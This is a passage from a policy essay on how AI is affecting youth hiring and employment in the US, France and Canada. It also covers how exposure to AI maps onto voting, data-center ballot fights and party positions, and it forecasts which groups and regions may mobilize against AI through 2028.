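Departures fell too, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Suppose an exposed occupation hired 100 young people a month in 2022 and lost 100. It now hires 72 and loses 77, so it shrinks by 5 a month, although an applicant's chances have fallen by more than a quarter. The fall in departures may be why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported heavy use of AI and other firms.

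Canadian evidence that AI has reduced employment is weaker still. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Another study by the agency, in the autumn, found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

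The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while workers have lost or left their jobs at about the same rate in both groups. Because this comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, part of the change may be unrelated to generative AI.

These results conflict less than the headlines suggest. In the United States and France, and to some extent in Canada, the people having difficulty are those trying to enter the job market. The dispute is over how much of that difficulty comes from AI and whether it is large enough to reduce total employment. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect, because the period is short and few firms have adopted AI on a large scale. In a 2025 survey it cites,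 62% of French people already thought AI put jobs at risk.

### What exposure can tell a forecaster

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the basic design of much of this research. Researchers score occupations by exposure to AI, then check whether employment has grown more slowly in the high-scoring ones. Some scores are based on which tasks a language model could do, as in the main Stanford comparison. Others are based on what people use a model for, which is closer to real adoption but reflects the customers of one company.

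Neither kind of score can identify the cause of a fall in employment, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. They employ more graduates, allow more work from home and may react differently to interest rates. If high interest rates made software firms stop hiring, a simple comparison would count the lost jobs as an effect of AI.

Comparing exposed with unexposed jobs can also miss a real effect. If AI led firms to cut entry-level hiring by 5% in every occupation, perhaps because managers were waiting to see what the software could do, both groups would show the same fall and the estimated effect would be zero. In Canada, youth hiring fell in both kinds of job. A weak economy would produce that result, but so would employers in general becoming cautious because of AI.

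### Two maps of the United States

Where exposed workers live matters politically. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings Institution report, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) scored every American county based on its mix of occupations and how people use Claude for the tasks in those occupations. Uses in which Claude does the task with little human input counted double.

Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and those 62 hold 75% of the group's population. They include New York County (Manhattan), San Francisco, Santa Clara County (Silicon Valley), King County (Seattle), Hennepin County (Minneapolis), and Boulder and Broomfield in Colorado. Republicans won the great majority of American counties that year, so 62 is far more than expected by chance. The main reason is that big cities have many offices and also vote Democratic.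 Muro and colleagues describe the pattern as a correlation and say it doesn't mean AI is changing anyone's vote.

Exposure to AI automation differs only modestly between states. In the most exposed, such as Massachusetts, New York and California, 13 to 17% of workers are in occupations that people already use AI to automate. In Mississippi, Wyoming, North Dakota and Nevada, the figure is 10 to 11%. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia are in the top fifteen, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin are in the middle, and Nevada is last in the country. Exposure to AI is therefore far less geographically concentrated than the arrival of Czech commuters in Bavaria was.

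A county's vote is also weak evidence of how its exposed workers vote. Manhattan's financial analysts may vote differently from its nurses. Muro and colleagues cite individual-level evidence from Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis, who found that Democrats are more likely than other Americans to use AI and to work in exposed jobs.

Exposure also leaves out how hard it would be for someone to find another job. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, added a measure of *adaptive capacity*, or how easily a worker who lost a job could move to another. They scored each occupation on its workers' savings and age, the population density where they work, and how many other jobs use the same skills. Among people who lost jobs in the Great Recession, for instance, those in their late fifties and early sixties were about 16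 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44.

About 37.1 million Americans work in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Of these, 26.5 million are in jobs with above-average adaptive capacity, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86% of them are women. Most do clerical work, and the largest groups are office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and receptionists and information clerks (965,000). Katherine, the receptionist at the Sydney clinic, did the same kind of work.

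These workers live in different places from the ones on the exposure map. The exposed workers who could adapt cluster in technology centers such as San Jose and Seattle. The vulnerable ones make up the largest shares of employment in smaller metropolitan areas, especially in the Mountain West and Midwest:

| Kind of place | Examples |
|---|---|
| College towns | Laramie, Wyoming; Huntsville, Texas; Stillwater, Oklahoma |
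| State capitals | Springfield, Illinois; Carson City, Nevada; Frankfort, Kentucky |
| Small towns | Parts of New Mexico and Oklahoma |

Universities and state governments employ many clerks, which probably explains most of this list. Vulnerable jobs are still a small share of employment in every metropolitan area, ranging from 2.4% to 6.9%.

Which places look most exposed to AI depends on the measure. Nevada is the least exposed state on a Brookings map based on what people actually do with Claude, where programming and marketing score high. But its capital, Carson City, stands out on another Brookings map based on what language models could do, which includes much routine office work that employers may not have handed over yet. Someone looking for opposition would search the suburbs of Seattle using the first map and Carson City using the second.

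The figure of 26.5 million is also less reassuring than it looks. Adaptive capacity is an average for an occupation, and the average software developer has savings and experience. A 23-year-old who wants to become one has little of either, and young people are the group that firms in the Stanford data have stopped hiring. Manning and colleagues note that their evidence is mostly from local layoffs, where a displaced worker could look for a similar job elsewhere. Shared skills would help much less if AI shrank several related occupations at once. The measure also covers only pay and the chance of finding a new job, while most workers in Jacobs's survey valued their job mainly for something else.

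### AI hiring and the 2024 election

*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate AI's effect on votes by comparing about 2,700 counties. Where the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills rose by one standard deviation more, the Democratic share of the 2024 presidential vote was 3.4 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 4.6. Because Democrats lost ground nationally between 2020 and 2024, this means in practice that these counties moved less toward Donald Trump than similar ones.

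Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. In Republican areas, where the effect was largest (about 5 points), they think moderate voters rewarded President Biden's party for a good local job market. In surveys, moderates and independents in counties with more AI hiring were less likely to be unemployed and thought better of the economy. In Democratic areas, where the effect was about 2 points, AI jobs seem to have attracted more graduates, who tend to vote Democratic.

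Antoniades and colleagues counted new jobs for people who build or use AI, whereas the robot studies measured machines that replace workers, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Suppose a company in Seattle hires ten engineers to write software that answers the phone at clinics, and a clinic in Laramie then lets its receptionists go. Seattle's score would rise, and Laramie's would stay the same. The study can therefore suggest how people vote where AI brings jobs, but it has no evidence on how they vote where AI eliminates them. Its result fits the "ordinary winners" who supported the governing party in Britain.

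The design is also weaker than its name suggests. Antoniades and colleagues call it a shift-share design, but it lacks the national trend that protects such a design from local causes. In their study, the score of county $c$ is

$$\Delta AI_c = \sum_j s_{cj}\,\Delta a_{cj}$$

where $s_{cj}$ is the share of the county's workers who were in occupation $j$ around 2009, and $\Delta a_{cj}$ is the rise in the share of advertisements for that occupation that ask for AI skills. The second term has a $c$ in it because it comes from the county's own advertisements. A standard design would use the national rise for each occupation, $\Delta a_j$.

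This allows local causes to affect the estimate again. If a university town wins a new research campus, job advertisements for AI skills increase there, graduates move in and the Democratic vote rises. All the votes that the campus brought are then counted as an effect of AI hiring. Antoniades and colleagues argue that the release of ChatGPT came as a surprise, so its timing had nothing to do with local politics. But ChatGPT became available everywhere on the same day, so its release can't explain why advertisements for AI skills rose more in one county than in another.

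They also describe the score as a measure of labor-market tightness. They divide AI vacancies per jobseeker by all vacancies per jobseeker:

$$\frac{AI/S}{V/S} = \frac{AI}{V}$$

The number of jobseekers, $S$, cancels out, leaving the proportion of advertisements that mention AI. A county in a boom and a county in a slump can have the same score, so the score alone doesn't show whether work was easy to find.

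The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. One standard deviation is a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the AI share of job advertisements. In a county with 3,000 advertisements and 50,000 voters, that would mean three more AI advertisements and 1,700 more Democratic votes. Three jobs can't directly change that many votes. They could be a sign of wider growth in professional work, but then the estimate would reflect that growth rather than the effect of AI. The reported effect on the margin of victory is also hard to reconcile with the main result. A party that takes 3.4 points from its only serious rival widens its margin by 6.8, but the estimate for the margin is about 0.5.

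Several checks support the study's result. The researchers found no such effect between 2016 and 2020, before AI was in wide use, so these counties weren't already moving toward the Democrats for the same reasons. The result holds after controlling for robots, Chinese imports and Covid deaths, and it doesn't depend on any single county. But the check on earlier years can't rule out changes that began after 2020, such as graduates moving away from big cities once they could work from home. Counties with more AI hiring probably did swing differently from others, but it is unknown how much of the difference AI hiring caused, and 3.4 points looks too high.

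### Ballots against data centers

So far, the clearest organized opposition to AI in the United States has been to data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

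Capital B reported that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Ballots don't record voters' reasons, and some voters surely had AI and jobs in mind as well, but the campaigners' complaints came from people living near a project, whatever their occupation. Harwood had a fight over a data center even though North Dakota is one of the states least exposed to AI, so a map of exposed occupations would not have identified the town.

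Like density stress in Switzerland, these complaints are about something people notice in daily life. Most people never see AI take a job, but they get an electricity bill every month. A data center also has a known location and owner, and neighbors can oppose its planning application at a public meeting. Threshing machines gave English laborers a similar target in 1830.

The results of these data center votes are a poor guide to national opinion about AI. Opponents usually get measures onto the ballot where they are already organized, so the results mostly leave out towns that welcome data centers. Voters who use AI regularly can also object to a substation next door. But these were binding choices by thousands of people, which makes them better evidence of backlash than survey answers or promises to sign a petition.

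At least two national politicians have tried to connect data centers to job losses. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. A few months later he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers nationwide. The bill could win support from people with different grievances, such as a farmer worried about his well and a graduate who can't find work.

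### Parties and unions

Elsewhere, parties have mostly welcomed AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* is based on about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. The researchers used a language model to find the speeches about AI and work, then classify what speakers thought AI would do to workers and what they wanted to do about it. The subject is coming up more often, but in 2026 it still appeared in fewer than 1% of speeches.

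When speakers proposed a response, 55.2% of the mentions were about investing in AI and helping firms adopt it. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for people who lose out only 2.3%. In the survey experiment in Spain, most respondents wanted compensation for dismissed workers. Politicians may think it is too early to talk about compensation when few voters have lost a job to AI. They may also prefer to promise growth.

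The positions of the parties don't match what the robot studies would lead one to expect:

| Party family | View of AI and work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats | Opportunity | Adoption and investment |
| Radical right | Opportunity | Adoption and investment |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Leans toward adoption |
| Greens | Leans toward threat | Split between regulation and adoption |
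| Radical left | Threat | Regulation and restriction |

Workers threatened by robots moved toward the radical right, but radical-right parties are not presenting AI as a danger to workers. In several countries they can already attract insecure voters by talking about migrants and national decline, as they did when robots threatened jobs. They also often talk about national strength in technology. A worker who fears AI would therefore hear the case for restricting it mainly from the far left, which in many countries is too small to form a government.

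Governing parties are also more likely to call AI an opportunity, and opposition parties to call it a threat, after controlling for country, year and type of party. Some parties may therefore change position after an election, so their current positions are a weak guide to who will lead a campaign. Speeches are also only a rough measure of political activity, since a party can fight hard over a planning law or a labor contract without giving many speeches in parliament.

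Many American unions, which would be natural organizers of a campaign about AI and jobs, have held back, probably in part because most of their members still have their jobs. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Construction unions have a more direct reason to stay out of the most popular fight, the one against data centers, because their members build them. A union federation that includes both electricians and office clerks would have to choose between new work for the electricians and protection for the clerks.

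### What a real test would need

Researchers have found no widespread displacement by AI in American payrolls up to June 2026, so American elections so far can't show how workers would vote if AI put large numbers of them out of work. The closest thing to a group that has lost out is young people whom firms didn't hire. County results can't isolate their votes, because they are a few percent of voters and live in nearly every county. Researchers would instead have to follow the same young people for several years, as Kurer did with routine workers, and record their job applications as well as their votes.

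The 2024 result also doesn't show whether places with AI hiring favored the left or the party in power, because the Democrats were both. A Republican now holds the presidency, but Antoniades and colleagues limit their argument to presidential races, where more moderates vote, so the first chance to repeat their comparison will be in 2028. If places with AI hiring swing toward the Republicans then, their voters are probably rewarding the party in office for good economic times. If they swing toward the Democrats again, it is more likely because AI jobs bring in graduates. Neither outcome would reveal much about places where AI only takes work away, unless someone also measures where that is happening.

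## Where the comparison fails

No election has yet followed large job losses from AI, so forecasters have to rely on evidence from other cases, and research on immigration offers the most elections, surveys and natural experiments. Economic models show that cheap software can affect pay differently from migrants. The political differences need separate attention because votes have shifted even where pay stayed the same. The table lists seven political differences and shows whether each makes backlash more or less likely than immigration research suggests, and how good the evidence is.

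| Difference from immigration | Effect on backlash | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI has no ethnicity or nationality | Less likely | Fairly high |
| AI has no local presence except data centers | Less likely in most places, more likely near data centers | High near data centers, moderate elsewhere |
| Many voters use AI and gain from it | Slightly less likely | Low |
| No established party exists to oppose AI | Less likely for now | High for 2026, low for 2028 and after |
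| The target is firms, and the remedy is regulation | Wider support, but fewer votes depend on it | Moderate |
| Many of the losers are educated office workers | More likely for each person who loses | Low |
| AI can reach a whole country at once | Unclear, and much harder to measure | High about the measurement |

### No foreigner to reject

Before 1930, residents of American cities reacted more to immigrants' religion than to competition for jobs. AI competes for work but doesn't belong to a group that voters already dislike, so estimates of how immigration moved votes probably overstate the effect AI will have. Layoff experiments in Spain and the United States support this, since people objected less to workers being replaced by machines than by foreigners. The gap was narrower in the American experiment, so it is uncertain how much the estimates overstate AI's effect.

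Politicians can portray AI as foreign, though. Outside the United States and China, most leading AI companies are foreign, and a European or Canadian party could campaign against American software much as Harari suggested at Davos.

Within the United States, the resentment is more about class. In June 2026 the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,533 people in the workforce. According to Groundwork's *AI at Work* (2026), 51% thought the benefits of AI at work would go only or mostly to owners and executives, and 6% thought they would go mostly or entirely to workers. An advocacy group has reasons to ask that question, but CBS News also found that large majorities think AI companies want more power for themselves and to replace workers. Immigration research offers little evidence on how much resentment of the rich changes votes.

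### No new neighbors

Software doesn't take up space on trains, so it can't cause the crowding that Swiss politicians complained about. In Upper Austria, the far right gained less in towns that housed refugees, seemingly because residents lived near them for months, and software can't have that effect either.

Using AI might make people less hostile to it, as contact with migrants may make people less hostile to immigration. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 54% of Americans who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country over the next decade, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after adjusting for party, age, education and income. But people who dislike AI probably avoid it, and a single survey isn't enough to separate that from an effect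 of using it.

AI lacks a local presence except for its data centers. In the same survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed new data centers in their area, close to the 64% of non-users who did. Overall opposition rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and the summer of 2026, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

It is harder to say how much of the opposition to data centers has to do with jobs. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The pollsters offered only those three reasons, so the poll couldn't measure fear for jobs. In focus groups after the November election, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works" (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Local opposition is certain, since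 towns have already voted, but blocking a data center doesn't keep AI software out of a town's offices.

### Voters who gain

People notice the benefits of AI more readily than those of immigration. Someone who uses AI to write a difficult letter knows that it helped and would lose that help if the government banned it, while few residents notice that a migrant picked the strawberries they bought. This ought to reduce support for the harshest measures against AI.

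The Annenberg figures allow a rough estimate of how much it helps. About 21% of respondents hadn't used AI in the past month, 34% used it heavily, and the remaining 45% used it a little. Weighting each group's pessimism by its size gives the survey's overall figure:

$$0.21 \times 54 + 0.45 \times 40 + 0.34 \times 29 \approx 39\%$$

If every non-user became a light user and came to think like one, total pessimism would fall only about 3 points, to about 36%. That is a generous estimate because using AI may not change people's minds.

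Opinion of AI has worsened as use has grown. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to look things up rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Opinion has worsened fastest among young people. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024, although they had become more familiar with it. Voters' own gains from AI may still limit how strict a ban they would accept, but those gains haven't made AI popular so far.

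### No party against AI

The Swiss People's Party already had voters, members and a practiced message when commuters began to cross the border in large numbers. Opponents of AI have no comparable party. In the speeches that *Meeting the Coming Wave* covers, party families differ little in how much they discuss AI and work. Even the radical left, whose speakers called AI a threat in roughly nine in ten of the speeches where they took a clear view, discussed the subject no more than other families did.

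This has probably helped keep the electoral effect small. Mills reports that when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters after the 2026 midterms what had driven their choice, AI came last, at 1%.

A party could fill the gap before the next presidential election. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes an analysis of 21 Democrats named as possible candidates. Their mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026, and technology became the second most common topic in their press releases, after jobs and the economy. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation, commissioned the analysis, and the count includes subjects such as phone bans in schools, so it overstates these Democrats' interest in AI. Republicans are more divided, because many of their voters worry about AI while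 President Trump has embraced the industry.

Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress in November. That is hard to reconcile with Cygnal's 1%, unless some voters who were angry about data centers gave the pollster another reason, such as the cost of living, since electricity bills could fall under either.

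### Firms as the target

A party that opposes immigration can promise to reduce how many people are let in, a number that governments are known to control, whereas a party that opposes AI has to say which uses it would restrict, in which firms, and how anyone would check. At the *Newsweek* event that Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, suggested rules on AI layoffs but accepted that it would be hard to enforce them or even to identify layoffs caused by AI.

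The demands in parliaments are correspondingly scattered, and each is harder to put in a short slogan than closing the border. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, 36% of the regulation that speakers mentioned was about copyright, the media and creative work, 27% was about protecting workers from displacement, and 13% was about matters such as software that manages staff.

On the other hand, firms are an easier target than migrants in some ways. People can attack software companies without risking an accusation of racism, and the companies are unpopular with voters of both parties. When Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to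 a public fund. Such a fund would share out the profits, but it would not restore jobs lost to software.

AI companies can also defend themselves politically. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, launched with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties. According to Chow, pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into victories. Overall, the evidence suggests that restrictions on AI companies will be widely popular but that few people vote on that issue alone.

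### Losers with degrees

*AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, covers workers in occupations where AI could do at least half of the tasks. Most have a bachelor's degree, and slightly more have an advanced degree (18%) than have no education beyond high school (17%).

People with degrees vote more often than people without them, so a group of dismissed analysts would probably cast more votes than an equally large group of dismissed packers. Office workers also find it easier to reach lawyers, journalists and officials. Writers and artists may be an early example. They are a small part of the workforce, but copyright and creative work take up the largest share of parliamentary discussion about regulating AI.

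The votes of workers exposed to AI may count for less because of where they live. The most exposed counties in the United States mostly vote Democratic already, so anger there could decide a primary without changing the general election result. In the commentary *AI & Jobs*, Leicht argues that Republicans could dismiss the job losses as "other people's jobs" in Democratic cities.

Belief that AI threatens people's jobs may also be starting to divide by party. *The Politics of AI*, by Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis, finds no clear difference between the parties through 2025 in how likely people thought AI was to displace them, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. This difference between AI and immigration has the least direct evidence, because no one has yet observed how a large group of graduates votes after losing its occupation.

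### A shock without unexposed places

Researchers learn little from comparing places when a shock reaches all of them at once, and this is a bigger problem for AI than it was for Chinese imports. According to EIG, the ten American local labor markets most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average.

If either shock moved votes by 2 points in a place with average exposure, and proportionally elsewhere, the places most exposed to imports would move by 11.6 points and those most exposed to AI by 2.4. The country as a whole would swing by 2 points in both cases, enough to decide a close election. But a researcher comparing places would struggle to detect the 0.4-point gap between the places most exposed to AI and the average place, because local votes change for many other reasons. Studies that follow individuals,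 or compare workers whose employers adopted AI at different times, have a better chance of detecting an effect.

It is much less clear whether this even spread makes backlash itself more likely. Fewer towns would lose their main source of work, which might make backlash less likely, since concentrated losses seem to have helped cause the riots of 1830. But a single national campaign could find an audience everywhere.

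### Chinese imports as a rival comparison

Chinese imports have become the main alternative to immigration as a precedent for AI because exposure to them was concentrated. American factories faced growing competition from China in the 1990s, and much more after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson called the result the "China shock". By EIG's measure, 82% of American workers had no exposure to it. About 5%, or 6 million people, worked in industries where Chinese imports grew by at least 15% of the industry's output between 1991 and 2007. In footwear, the increase was 77% of output.

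Many people who lost factory jobs stayed where they were and stopped looking for work, though economists had expected them to move to places with more jobs. EIG estimates that 1 to 2 million jobs were lost to China. *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg 2026) gives about 4 million and attributes 59.3% of the factory jobs lost from 2001 to 2019 to China. Total factory employment fell by a little over 4 million in those years, so that share is about 2.5 million jobs, closer to EIG's range.

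The political effects were also large. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied elections from 2000 to 2016 and found that counties more exposed to trade shifted toward the Republican presidential candidate. In congressional elections, exposed majority-white areas became more likely to choose conservative Republicans, and exposed majority-minority areas became more likely to choose liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both. The paper describes its evidence as "strong though not definitive". The reaction split along racial lines even though imports bring no new residents, so ethnicity may also shape the politics of AI, even though AI has no ethnicity.

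EIG argues that AI will do less damage than the China shock because it affects people and places that can adapt. Over 16 years, low-paid workers in the industries most exposed to imports lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial pay compared with similar workers in other industries, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. But the best-paid workers could move to office and professional jobs that weren't under the same pressure, and AI competes in that kind of work. EIG's exposure scores also rely partly on ratings from an early version of GPT-4, and models can now do far more. EIG does consider a harsher case in which AI quickly affects 27% of workers. It thinks this is unlikely because data centers take time to build, and it expects that lower interest rates would help more against a national slump than they did against a local one.

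Others disagree about how much the two shocks have in common. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote on his blog that AI was "following the same playbook" and expects large gains, Rogelberg reports. Autor himself says AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock". He expects it to affect particular functions within jobs instead of particular regions, and he points out that Chinese competition hurt American firms while AI will make many of them more productive. This matters politically because the owner and workers of a furniture factory could lobby for the same tariff, but an insurer that saves money by replacing its clerks has no reason to join their campaign. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, draws a closer parallel, in which the middle class loses this time and populists gain as a result.

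Research on Chinese imports is the better guide to what happens when an employer such as a call center closes for good, including how long the town suffers, which workers recover and whether voters desert moderate politicians. Research on immigration is better on whom people blame, how much they worry about the country rather than themselves, and what a campaign can achieve when few people have lost anything. AI has so far mostly reduced the hiring of young people, so the immigration research fits 2026 better. The import research will become more useful if mass layoffs begin.

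### Rhetoric without measurable harm

Someone could accept all seven differences and still make a good case for the immigration comparison. Anti-immigrant parties gained votes near the Swiss border without any measured loss of pay or jobs, probably because politicians talked about overcrowding. If rhetoric can win votes without economic losses, it matters less that AI affects different workers or spreads differently, because a party only needs a complaint that voters recognize.

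Americans already worry more about AI's effect on the country than on themselves, as they do with immigration. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own job becoming obsolete. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally pessimistic about jobs in general, at 71% and 73%.

The AI industry has also supplied some of the rhetoric. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the *Newsweek* event that AI executives' public warnings about job losses had added to people's anxiety. Swiss politicians had no comparable statements to use, because the commuters never said they would take anyone's job. Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates*, a commentary, predicts that an opportunistic movement will campaign to ban AI instead of regulating it, and will win the argument the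 way "build a wall" beat more careful immigration policies. A halt to data center construction would be a simple enough demand for such a campaign, and New York has already stopped issuing permits for large data centers.

The reply is persuasive about whether backlash needs job losses, but less so about how strong the backlash would be. Swiss politicians could build on decades of campaigning against foreigners, whereas when researchers tested a pessimistic speech about AI, it made people no more willing to sign a petition. Although 70% of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, Cygnal found that the issue decided the votes of only 1%. But that is only one election, and Austria's Freedom Party took well over a decade to grow from a minor party into a large one.

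## Which groups and regions may mobilize against AI

Many more Americans worry about AI than base their vote on it, so a forecaster can't tell who will act just from who is worried. This forecast runs through 2028 and mostly covers the United States, where most of the evidence on AI comes from.

### Stakes and means

Six predictors have held up across the research. Three concern a group's stakes, or what it could lose:

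- AI does nearly the same work. In Bavaria, the people who lost out competed directly with the commuters.
- The group has low adaptive capacity. Threshing machines led to fewer riots where laborers lived near a factory town.
- Change is fast and local, as it was near the Swiss border.

The other three concern its means, or how easily it can act:

- People can name what threatens them, as programmers could name the H-1B visa.
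- They already have an organization, such as a union or a party.
- Politicians have taken up the issue.

Scoring each predictor 0, 1 or 2 gives every group a total out of 6 for stakes and another for means. Residents near the Swiss border score about 2 for stakes and 6 for means, and many of them voted for anti-immigrant parties. The laborers of 1830, who rioted until the army stopped them, score about 5 for stakes and 2 for means. Factory workers who competed with robots score about 4 for stakes and 1 for means, and some of them turned to the radical right. So people with strong means may oppose a change that harms them little, while people with high stakes and weak means may become violent or turn against somebody else. These cases can't confirm the scheme, because the predictors came from them.

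### Groups

The scores for American groups are judgments, and another reader could score most of them a point higher or lower. The numbers in parentheses are in the same order as the two lists above.

| Group | Stakes | Means | Main reason | Forecast to the end of 2028 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents near data centers | 3 (0+1+2) | 6 (2+2+2) | A known site, a public hearing and a monthly bill | Win most local votes | High |
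| Writers, artists and translators | 4 (2+1+1) | 5 (2+1+2) | Named products, some strong unions, copyright law | Contract limits on AI and new copyright rules | Moderate |
| Drivers and dockworkers | 2 (1+1+0) | 5 (2+2+1) | Strong unions and visible machines | Delay automation in some ports and states | Moderate |
| Clerical and administrative staff | 4 (2+2+0) | 3 (1+1+1) | Few other jobs to move to, few unions in private offices | Bargaining in public offices, little elsewhere | Low |
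| Software workers | 3 (2+0+1) | 2 (2+0+0) | Heavy exposure, but savings and no unions | More anger at visas than campaigns against AI | Low |
| Young graduates seeking a first office job | 4 (2+1+1) | 1 (0+0+1) | Nobody tells them what took the job | Votes in primaries, little organization | Low |

Residents near data centers have already mobilized against them. Mills reports that in November's 41 local contests, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both become more skeptical of data centers before the election.

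Among creative workers, journalists have the strongest means of resisting AI. NewsGuild members won an arbitration case that forced Politico's owner to shut down two AI tools in May 2026, according to *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026). Translators are easier to replace but often work alone as freelancers, so they would score lower for organization. AI can do little of nurses' hands-on work, yet National Nurses United, which has more than 225,000 members, insists that hospitals get the union's approval for any technology that affects patients. An organized group may therefore resist AI early even if its jobs are fairly safe.

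Dockworkers closed ports on the East and Gulf coasts for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and their contract, which runs until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Truck drivers have less control over their industry, but an empty driver's seat makes their replacement easy to see. The Teamsters union has campaigned for state laws that would require a person on board heavy autonomous trucks.

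Clerks may get help from politicians who also oppose offshoring. In 2025 a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would give callers the right to ask for a person in the United States. The bill addresses software and foreign call centers together, which could attract voters who object to only one of them. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also wants guarantees that employers won't use AI to lay people off or cut their pay, but it has few members in private offices who could strike for them.

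AI covers 75% of programmers' tasks, the highest share for any occupation, according to Anthropic data that Saunders cites in *AIPolitics 15*. Most software workers have savings and skills that other employers want, and many earn their living by building AI systems. Persily hears fears of displacement even from technically skilled Stanford students, who are also exposed to AI but lack those savings.

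Young graduates have the weakest means to mobilize because they have neither an employer to bargain with nor a product to blame. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years training and going into debt for careers that AI might end. Those workers had a union, which most young jobseekers lack. Young graduates could still matter in elections, because a presidential candidate can reach them online without any local organization.

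This ranking gives more weight to means than to stakes. If stakes counted for more, clerks and young graduates would move to the top, and drivers and dockworkers to the bottom. Creative workers rank near the top either way, so their position depends least on the weights. The estimates of stakes could also be wrong. Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla, whose work the political scientist Andy Hall cites, point out that complex jobs combine many tasks and are hard to automate fully. A simpler job that AI can barely do today could therefore disappear before a programmer's.

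### Regions

The same scores for places rest on thinner evidence, since people in the same county can have opposite interests.

| Place | Stakes | Means | Likely form of opposition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural counties with planned data centers | 3 (0+1+2) | 6 (2+2+2) | Ballot measures and refused permits | High |
| Large Democratic metropolitan areas | 3 (2+0+1) | 3 (0+1+2) | Primaries, city and state rules | Moderate |
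| Suburbs in swing states | 2 (1+0+1) | 3 (1+1+1) | Data center fights, possibly votes over office jobs | Low |
| College towns and state capitals | 4 (2+2+0) | 2 (0+1+1) | Bargaining with public employers | Low |

The forecast for rural counties is that the recent mobilization will continue. It is most likely to fail in poor counties, which may accept a data center for the tax revenue. Mamo said some parts of the country want the development and thought a national ban would be a mistake.

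Large Democratic cities have the most exposed office workers. They also have many people who earn more because of AI, and places with more AI hiring moved less toward Trump in 2024. These two groups would pull the local vote in different directions, so any conflict over AI is likely to be inside the Democratic Party. These cities' lead in using AI is also shrinking. Saunders reports that the top five states' share of Claude use, on a per-person measure, fell from 30% to 24% between August 2025 and February 2026.

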